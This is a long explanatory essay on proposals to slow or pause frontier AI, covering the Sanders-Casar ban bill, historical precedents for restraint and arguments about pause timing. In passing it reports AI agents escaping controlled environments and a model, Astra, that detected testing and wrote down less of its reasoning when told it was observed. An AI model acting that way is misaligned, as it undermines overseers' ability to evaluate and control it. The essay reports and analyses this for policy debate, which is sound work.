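Limits on research apply to individual people, while limits on chips mostly affect companies and governments. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they accept it here only because they think a long halt would fail without it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

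American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who had worked on restricted topics, with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. They could also track researchers' employment and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from restricted research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They would exempt research on particular uses such as drug discovery, though a scientist could still break the law by teaching a class. They also suggest paying researchers well to do other work.

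American courts might not allow this, because the First Amendment protects publishing. The closest precedent is nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been secret by default in the United States, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government relied on this rule when it sued *The Progressive* over its hydrogen bomb article in 1979, but it dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

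American law has other precedents for limiting what inventors can do with their ideas. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets government agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use inventions that affect national security, and agencies have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on cryptography. Until 1996 the government also used arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography.

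These precedents make a narrow ban on dangerous methods plausible, but the proposed restrictions on AI research would be far wider. Knowledge of AI is spread across companies and universities, and much of it has ordinary commercial uses. Courts would probably be more likely to uphold a limit on training runs than a limit on papers and lectures, because a limit on training runs restricts conduct rather than speech.

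### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced models.

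Under Sen. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and stop doing business for good, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

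The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have not described superintelligence consistently. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say existing models already qualify. The later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds humans in most areas. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

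Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) examines the bill's broadest restrictions, which apply to systems with "precursor characteristics." These are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside their own company.

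Reason argues that this would outlaw models that frontier developers already use. The sponsors claim in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. METR's findings about Anthropic also support Reason's argument, though people could disagree about whether they show AI "greatly" accelerating research.

Reason is probably right about the text. The sponsors might not see this as a flaw, since they want to stop advanced development at once, but it is a serious problem for people trying to obey the law. A developer can count the FLOP in a training run, as the draft treaty requires, but can't be sure before training whether a model will have one of the traits. The word "possess" could also cover someone who downloads an open-weight model that turns out to have one. A prosecutor would still have to show recklessness, but that may not reassure a hobbyist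 facing up to 20 years in prison.

Raus (2026) objects in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that superintelligence has no agreed definition, that China wouldn't comply, and that governments should instead enforce existing laws against fraud and hacking. Those laws can punish a person who misuses a model, but they do little about a developer that loses control of one. The objection about China is stronger, because the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements but would impose the ban at home before they were reached. Chinese companies could catch up in the meantime.

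The technology think tank ITIF (2026) emphasises the medical advances and lower prices that more capable AI could bring. A ban would delay those benefits too, unless narrower AI could provide them.

Some people inside the companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. It would not restrict most uses of AI, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement. The magazine Reason points out that the September bill mentions the term once and never defines it.

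### Where governments stand in late 2026

The American government prefers voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He has also announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that he was resisting calls for more oversight, including from the heads of AI companies, and that the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill was still in committee in November.

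Congress is more divided than the White House. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight after AI agents escaped from controlled environments. Oversight is much less than a ban, but it could give officials some of the information they would need for a later ban.

China has not publicly moved towards a halt like the one in the draft treaty. The *Global Times* reacted with hostility to Amodei's September proposal, but that isn't a formal refusal, and nobody has yet tested how China would respond to an American offer that limited both countries equally.

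In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban on superintelligence with support from the campaign group ControlAI. His proposal is not government policy. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

All three governments endorsed the G20's Carolina Principles at the start of September. According to Forkast, these advise countries against creating new regulators specifically for AI and favour applying each industry's existing rules. The principles don't rule out a treaty, but the Sanders and Casar bill and the draft treaty would both need the kind of new body the principles discourage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and would start with smaller steps to build trust, such as sharing information.

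## How earlier technologies were restrained and who defied the restraint

Scientists have withheld results and paused experiments, and governments have given up weapons they could have built. Somebody usually defied the restraint, but the effects varied widely. The first attempt to keep nuclear fission secret failed within days because of one refusal. The first scientist to edit the genes of babies went to prison, and nobody is known to have copied the work.

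### The fission secret

In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, those could split more atoms, and the chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men wanted to be cautious. To Fermi that meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he thought "the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen".

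The next experiment, to test whether fission releases neutrons, took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source. Only two groups were doing it, one at Columbia and the other under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. By mid-March both had found that it does. Joliot's team published the result at once. The Columbia physicists asked their journal to hold their papers back, and Fermi went along with the majority, though he still disapproved of withholding them.

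At the end of March, Szilard's circle telegraphed Paris with a plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a group in Washington said it would withhold its results.

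Joliot refused, and on 22 April his team published an estimate that each split released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done so for the same reason. The Columbia team gave up and published too.

Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed credit for its discoveries to win funding for nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away and expected any private papers to reach Germany anyway. Because of a misleading American news release, they also believed the key result was already public. Above all, they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a secrecy pact. The pact depended mainly on two groups, but it failed partly because the French thought they had many competitors.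 In February Fermi had written to Joliot that every nuclear physics laboratory was probably studying fission, and he hadn't mentioned secrecy. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it.

Publication continued freely for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project. Then the war changed people's minds. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. Fermi had lost his temper at the idea of withholding results, but Columbia asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of.

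Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection either, published the first step of that route. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. The committee, which had no government involvement, promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

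Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to establish, since Germany's project had other problems. The secrecy was also a clue to Soviet physicists, who later noticed that well-known names had vanished from American journals. The censorship may have slowed Germany, but it didn't slow the technology, because the United States used the withheld results itself and had a bomb by 1945.

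### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist feared that the bacteria might spread cancer, so Mertz and Berg dropped the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that their caution gave other scientists an opportunity. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer cloned genes in bacteria using a technique that Mertz had helped to invent, but with genes that didn't come from viruses, and the patents went to them.

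In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to stop giving bacteria antibiotic resistance they didn't already have and to stop joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. The letter advised only caution with other animal DNA. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to proceed with precautions, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned into guidelines the following year.

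No scientist is known to have broken the pause in the seven months before the meeting. Berg (1995) wrote that it was "universally observed" although many scientists objected. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase, so it may not be independent confirmation, and nobody was inspecting laboratories. But it is plausible that most scientists complied, because the pause covered a narrow set of experiments, its organisers had promised a conference to review it, and Cohen and Boyer had both signed the letter. There was also little money at stake yet. The meeting's summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet but were expected to have some.

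Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, during the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, where Boyer worked, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, this began as a mistake, but the scientists kept working with the clones after discovering the error and only later destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

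Cloning natural human insulin DNA required a laboratory with the strictest level of containment. Genentech legally avoided this rule by building an artificial gene, which the guidelines didn't restrict, and by September 1978 its scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines later that year. The pause had delayed some experiments by about seven months, and the guidelines had changed how people did the work more than they slowed it.

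Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated. The San Francisco breach therefore did no known harm. If the fears had been right, one careless laboratory might have caused a disaster that the guidelines would not have prevented.

### Gene-edited babies

Editing an embryo's genes can change what a child passes on to later generations. Many countries forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports a survey of 39 countries, in which 25 banned human genome editing by law and four, including China, banned it through guidelines that are harder to enforce. No treaty covers human genome editing, and *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of “Othering”* describes the international moratorium as dependent on scientists' good faith.

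In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, and a third child, from another couple, was born later. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison on charges of deceiving the medical authorities, according to Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, which relays a New York Times interview with him. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that the organisers of an international summit said the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a responsible path towards them. It also reports that several prominent scientists called for a moratorium.

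*Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, He Jiankui was still the only researcher known to have edited human embryos for implantation. Nearly eight years without a known imitator is a long time for something one little-known scientist managed to do. But the restraint isn't the only reason. Most scientists think the technique is still too risky, and many couples can already avoid passing on a disease by using IVF and choosing an unaffected embryo.

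Secret breaches are also possible. McCarthy describes a girl's death in a gene-editing trial at a leading Shanghai hospital in 2025. The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment caused her death, but the penalties were minor and the public learned of it only from journalists. The trial didn't involve embryos, but it shows that a respected institution can conceal a serious failure even after China tightened its rules.

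He Jiankui resumed his career after prison. He no longer has his passport, but he lives in a government-backed research centre near Beijing, in an apartment paid for by a sponsor he won't name. He says he experiments only on mice and that a government-funded medical academy has offered him a job.

Companies are now putting pressure on the restraint around embryo editing, partly because newer editing methods are more precise. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests its methods on cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive hopes the results will persuade Congress to let regulators consider trials. Another company, Preventive, has raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman and his husband. The Independent relays a report that Preventive considered running tests in the United Arab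 Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". A single permissive country could undermine bans everywhere else, though producing each edited child would still require a clinic, willing parents and a pregnancy.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since March 1975 and forbids its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states. The treaty has no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are much harder to identify than nuclear ones.

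The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

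The treaty therefore didn't delay the Soviet Union. It may have restrained others, and Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years. But states can have such weapons without using them, as the Soviet Union did with its huge arsenal. Biological weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people. Grace lists them among the technologies that people have restrained, but allows that they may simply not be useful.

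Nuclear weapons are useful to a government that fears invasion, but they have spread less than people expected. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he wanted support for a treaty banning nuclear tests, so comparing his figure with the outcome probably overstates what restraint achieved.

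Better evidence of restraint comes from countries that pursued nuclear weapons and then stopped. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If nine countries have nuclear weapons now, around three quarters of those programmes produced no lasting arsenal.

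Several things slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The material for a bomb comes from reactors or enrichment plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accept inspections, and the United States offered its allies protection so they wouldn't need their own bombs. Some delays had nothing to do with caution, and Maas cites bureaucratic infighting in India as an example. Determined states still built bombs. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but its neighbours Japan and South Korea have not built their own.

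Nuclear non-proliferation measures held back countries that were behind in developing the weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. Non-proliferation is therefore a better precedent for keeping advanced AI from those who don't yet have it than for slowing the leading companies.

### Why some restraints held

| Technology | Inputs | Reward for going on | Penalty | Could one holdout do the harm? |
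|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Rare skills and equipment | Credit and funding | None | Yes, by publishing |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1978 | Materials shared among a few laboratories | Small at first, large by 1977 | Possible loss of federal funding after 1976 | Many scientists feared so |
| Gene-edited babies | Embryos, a clinic and willing parents | Small so far | Prison in some countries | Only to a few families at first |
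| Biological weapons | Easy to hide | Doubtful | Little in practice | Yes, with a contagious disease |
| Nuclear weapons | Scarce and hard to hide | High | Sanctions and isolation | Yes, though nobody has used one in war since 1945 |

Scarce inputs helped a great deal in restraining nuclear weapons, but they aren't enough by themselves. The pact to withhold fission results collapsed even though only two groups could do the key experiment. Joliot faced no penalty for publishing and stood to lose credit and money if he waited. By contrast, biological weapons are easy to hide, yet most states seem to have done without them, probably in part because they didn't want them much.

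Scientists kept to a short pause on recombinant DNA work while it had no commercial use, but within three years some of them were treating the rules casually as they raced to make insulin. Many of the same people were involved throughout, so the change more likely reflects the money at stake, and perhaps fading fear, than a difference in character.

It also mattered who asked for restraint. Berg's letter came from leaders of the field, including people whose own experiments it stopped, whereas Szilard had no job and little standing. He later realized that he was asking young physicists to give up publications their careers depended on, and suggested adding to their salaries in return. Breit's committee partly addressed this problem by preserving the original dates of the physicists' papers. Measures like these reduce what people lose by holding back, so restraint depends less on unusual self-sacrifice.

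The effect of penalties is the hardest to judge. He Jiankui's prison sentence may have deterred imitators, but he was caught because he announced what he had done, and someone who wanted gene-edited children rather than fame would have kept quiet.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Training frontier AI models, like building nuclear weapons, requires scarce, visible hardware. In other ways, AI is a much less promising case for restraint. Maas observes that countries and companies found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to build, earned no money during development, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. AI companies sell each model while developing the next, and several are competing with one another. Maas concludes that people should be less pessimistic about restraint but not highly optimistic.

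Many of the technologies in the Verfassungsblog essay also offered little reward. Governments dropped nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the cost. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. If people abandoned a technology because it worked badly, that doesn't show they would abandon one that works well.

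Grace's example of strep A vaccines is harder for sceptics to dismiss. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But a drug company can't sell its product without a regulator's approval, so defying the ban would have earned it very little. An AI developer can profit from a model by using it privately for research or to write software, even if a government forbids its sale.

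The historical record is also biased, possibly in both directions. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because unbuilt weapons get little attention, while failures of arms control are famous. But failed restraint can be just as easy to miss. Anyone judging the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 would not have known the true scale of Biopreparat, and the San Francisco breach came to light through a rumour. A pact that collapses before anyone has heard of it may leave no trace. Even a long list of successes therefore can't provide a success rate to apply to AI. It can refute the claim that people always build whatever is powerful or profitable, and the nuclear case alone provides much of the evidence against that claim.

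The analogy between AI and weapons is weakest when it comes to copying. An online essay, *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop its spread, because later countries can copy a design that already works. A country that copies a nuclear weapon design still needs uranium or plutonium, and a doctor who copies a gene-editing method still needs embryos and patients, but someone who copies an AI model needs only the hardware to run it.

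Different parts of AI have different precedents. Controls on chips could slow the training of new models, much as controls on plutonium slowed the spread of bombs. New methods and published weights are more like Joliot's neutron count, which no one could control once it was published. Hardware controls have to take effect before a dangerous model is trained and released, whereas nuclear inspectors could still do useful work decades after physicists understood the bomb.

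The recombinant DNA pause, the closest match to a voluntary pause by AI companies, lasted seven months, about as long as the estimated American lead over China. Biologists needed that time only to agree at Asilomar on containment rules for experiments they largely understood, but AI developers would need to learn how to control systems that nobody has yet built. The length of the DNA pause is therefore little guide to how long that would take.

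## Arguments over whether to slow AI at all

Even people who think governments could slow AI disagree about whether they should. In November 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause in frontier AI development. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that developers should often hurry until they have a very powerful AI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Amodei wants AI development to slow now but not stop.

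### What extra time could buy

The basic case for slowing AI is that making it safe takes time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that developers will fail to make AI safe if each generation arrives before they know how to control it. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who accepts that this could happen but still rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die if it does.

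Grace points out that a year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, so people would need to use only a tiny fraction of that time well for the delay to help. Relations between governments might improve. Public opinion can change fast, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, so a one-year delay might lead to a longer one. In September, Amodei argued for an extra year or two and called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

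The figure of eight billion is a little misleading, since very few people work on AI safety. The main technical task is alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow to solve a hard version of the problem, so AI models would have to do much of the work. A slowdown would then have to leave those models enough computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that even today's geniuses could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of raising human intelligence to take more than a decade. A delay of a year or two is therefore worth much more to people who trust AI models to help with safety research than to people who don't.

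### Delays that don't last

Grace quotes Yudkowsky's warning that if the most powerful developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment. He expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. This is a good reason to think delay alone can't solve the problem, but delay could still help. If researchers had a 10% chance of finding a solution in any given year, they would have a 19% chance of finding one in two extra years. Grace also notes that regulation and public distaste often delay technologies by much more than a year or two.

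Bostrom has the opposite worry, that a temporary pause might never end. Whenever the date for resuming arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Grace finds a permanent halt hard to take seriously. A permanent halt is a more plausible result of a strictly enforced worldwide ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue, than of a pause by a few companies, which competition would soon end.

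### "Someone else will do it"

A second dangerous AI can add to the danger from the first. This weakens an argument developers often make, that holding back is pointless because a rival will build the same thing. Suppose two companies' AIs each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If only the rival builds one, the risk is 20%. If both build and their failures are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 36%. The second AI adds no risk only if both would fail in exactly the same circumstances.

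A company could reply that its own AI would be safer and would stop the rival's from ever being used. This argument works only if both claims are true, and a company that expects to profit is poorly placed to judge either.

Carlsmith lists several reasons for a company to drop out of the AI race even if others continue. It might want to reduce the pressure on its rivals to race, or to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, or it might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity. It could still do safety research and give away the results, although it would fall behind the frontier.

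### If the careful stop and the careless lead

Bostrom warns that a pause could shift AI work towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. If the rules exempted national security, the work might move from companies into military projects, with less outside oversight. Public pressure could also produce a badly aimed law, such as one that covers companies that say they are building superintelligence but not an equally capable competitor that says it only makes software tools.

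Carlsmith is particularly concerned that if democracies slow down, they could give up their lead to an authoritarian government, which might then use AI to dominate the world permanently. He thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

A leading developer can slow down without falling behind. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead to take precautions, because this needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The drawback is that today's leads last only months.

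Grace built a simple model in which a careful developer does best by spending everything on safety, even though that means giving up the race. The developer's rival spends nothing on safety. An AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of destroying the world and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is also more likely to misuse a successful AI. Spending everything on safety cuts the careful developer's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but the rival gets half of the safety benefit. In the model, bringing the certain winner halfway to full safety is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe AI.

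Grace says the model probably isn't very good, and its result depends on the rival using the research. Another American company might well use it, but a government racing in secret might not, so the model gives a company a better reason to slow down than it gives a country. Who leads also matters less if nobody knows how to control the AI, because the winner's good intentions would then make little difference.

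### The overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused hardware or ideas that lets progress jump once a slowdown ends. Bostrom fears that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, and that AI would then advance explosively when the pause ended. That could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker models in between.

Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs normally grows fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given ability threefold a year. Together they give a 15-fold yearly gain, or 225-fold over two years. Governments now stop all frontier training for two years, then let companies use whatever chips and methods exist. If chips have improved the possible training run by a factor *H*, and algorithms have improved by a factor *A*, the lasting delay is

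24 − 12 × ln(*HA*) / ln(15) months.

| During the two-year pause | Jump when it ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms advance as usual | 225-fold | none |
| Chips advance as usual, algorithms stand still | 25-fold | 10 months |
| Both advance at half the usual rate | 15-fold | 12 months |
| Algorithms advance as usual, the stock of chips stands still | 9-fold | 14 months |
| Both stand still | none | 24 months |

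These figures ignore the few months it takes to train the first new model. They also apply only to abilities too advanced to arrive with the jump at the end of the pause. An ability that would have arrived six months into the pause arrives when the pause ends, so it is 18 months late in every row except the last, where it is 24 months late. In the top row, the pause delays everything due in the next two years but nothing due after that. If the danger is just over two years away, such a pause gains almost no time and replaces a series of gradually stronger models with one large jump.

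The outcome in the top row is unlikely. Companies might order fewer chips if they couldn't train new models, though they would still need some to serve customers. Researchers would also struggle to learn which new methods worked at large scale. But a pause that restricts only training could easily lose half of the time it gained, and perhaps more.

Governments could reduce the jump after a pause by limiting chip production as well as training, or by lifting the limits on training gradually. If they let training runs grow only fivefold a year from their pre-pause size, companies couldn't use all their accumulated chips at once. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a training pause that ends suddenly than against controls on hardware.

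People have also used overhangs to argue for going faster. If spending on hardware will rise at a fixed rate anyway, using all the available hardware now leaves less room for a sudden jump later, when AI is more dangerous. Grace thinks this argument could be right or wrong and knows of no analysis that settles it.

### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Another argument for hurrying is that researchers can't test safety methods properly until they have the AI they are worried about. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can examine the actual system, run it under tight controls, and use its abilities to speed up their work. In his model, safety improves very fast for the first weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. Progress then slows to roughly its rate before the windfall for several years, and finally becomes very slow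 as researchers run out of easier problems.

If this is right, a month of delay at that stage is worth far more than a month now. In the model, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years once the AI exists, and in many cases to build it sooner than developers otherwise would. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An early pause could even do harm, since people who decided it had been pointless would be less willing to pause again.

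But the stages are assumptions, and the plan works only if developers can stop at the right moment. Christiano doubts that they can. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and until 2026 led safety work at the American government's main AI agency. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security, rules and risk management they would need to slow it down later.

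Poor security makes a late pause especially risky. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano's warning that if a company built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of someone stealing it or the methods behind it.

Developers may also fail to notice when it is time to stop. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More capable models may give researchers more to study but also make the evidence harder to trust.

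These objections don't refute the idea of a safety windfall, but they are a reason to prepare ways of slowing AI before relying on them. Lifland thinks one benefit of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is that it lets the company practise slowing down.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

A government can restrain its own companies without taking control of their AI. Carlsmith compares this to aviation, where the regulator approves aircraft but doesn't build them. But rival countries have no neutral regulator they both trust. An international body would have to examine a developer's methods before it could approve the next model, and the United States would probably assume that anything it showed that body would reach China.

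Countries could avoid this problem by sharing all their secrets or merging their work into one project. One country could also become powerful enough to impose rules on all the others. Carlsmith fears that efforts to restrain AI will push countries toward these outcomes and leave very few people in control of the most powerful AI.

Making sure that nobody was improving algorithms in secret would also take a lot of surveillance. Carlsmith calls such a surveillance system "extremely scary in itself". Bostrom likewise worries that the machinery for enforcing a pause could make the world more totalitarian.

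Carlsmith replies that a large coalition of countries could probably prevent anyone from building a world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, without monitoring every researcher. The coalition could tighten the limits as algorithms improved. Racing ahead could concentrate power too, in whichever company or government gained a large lead, and a slowdown would allow more time to build safeguards against that. Governments could also divide authority among independent bodies and give their powers an expiry date.

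The danger is therefore greatest with bans meant to last for decades, such as the draft treaty, which includes interviews of researchers and limits on publishing. The danger is a poor reason to oppose a law that makes American companies wait 60 days before using a new model for research.

Bostrom also expects some measures for slowing AI to create paperwork that delays useful products without reducing the real risks. Grace answers that regulators can slow a technology without understanding it, since poorly informed rules routinely do so. This is convincing for rules that cover the whole field. But a law that delayed hospital software and didn't restrict the training of frontier models would sacrifice benefits without making anyone safer.

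### The cost in lives

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, delaying it by a year could result in around 60 million more deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom's simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

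(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

A more useful version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the present risk of catastrophe, and let *r* be the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> before superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> afterwards. The best time to wait is

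*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)] years,

or no time at all if that comes out negative. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as each extra year removes more risk from AI than it adds from everything else. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress usually makes it not worth the deaths.

Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 2.5% a year, or one in 40. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, because only about 0.75% of people die each year. Carlsmith also wants to count future generations. For humanity as a whole, the cost of waiting is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1% a year. With a starting risk of 20% from AI, Bostrom's formula gives these results:

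| Yearly risk of waiting | Best wait if research cuts AI risk by 10% a year | AI risk left | Best wait if research cuts AI risk by 50% a year | AI risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, people alive today) | 8 months | 19% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, people alive today) | 11 years | 6% | 4.4 years | 1% |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, humanity's survival) | 29 years | 1% | 7 years | 0.1% |

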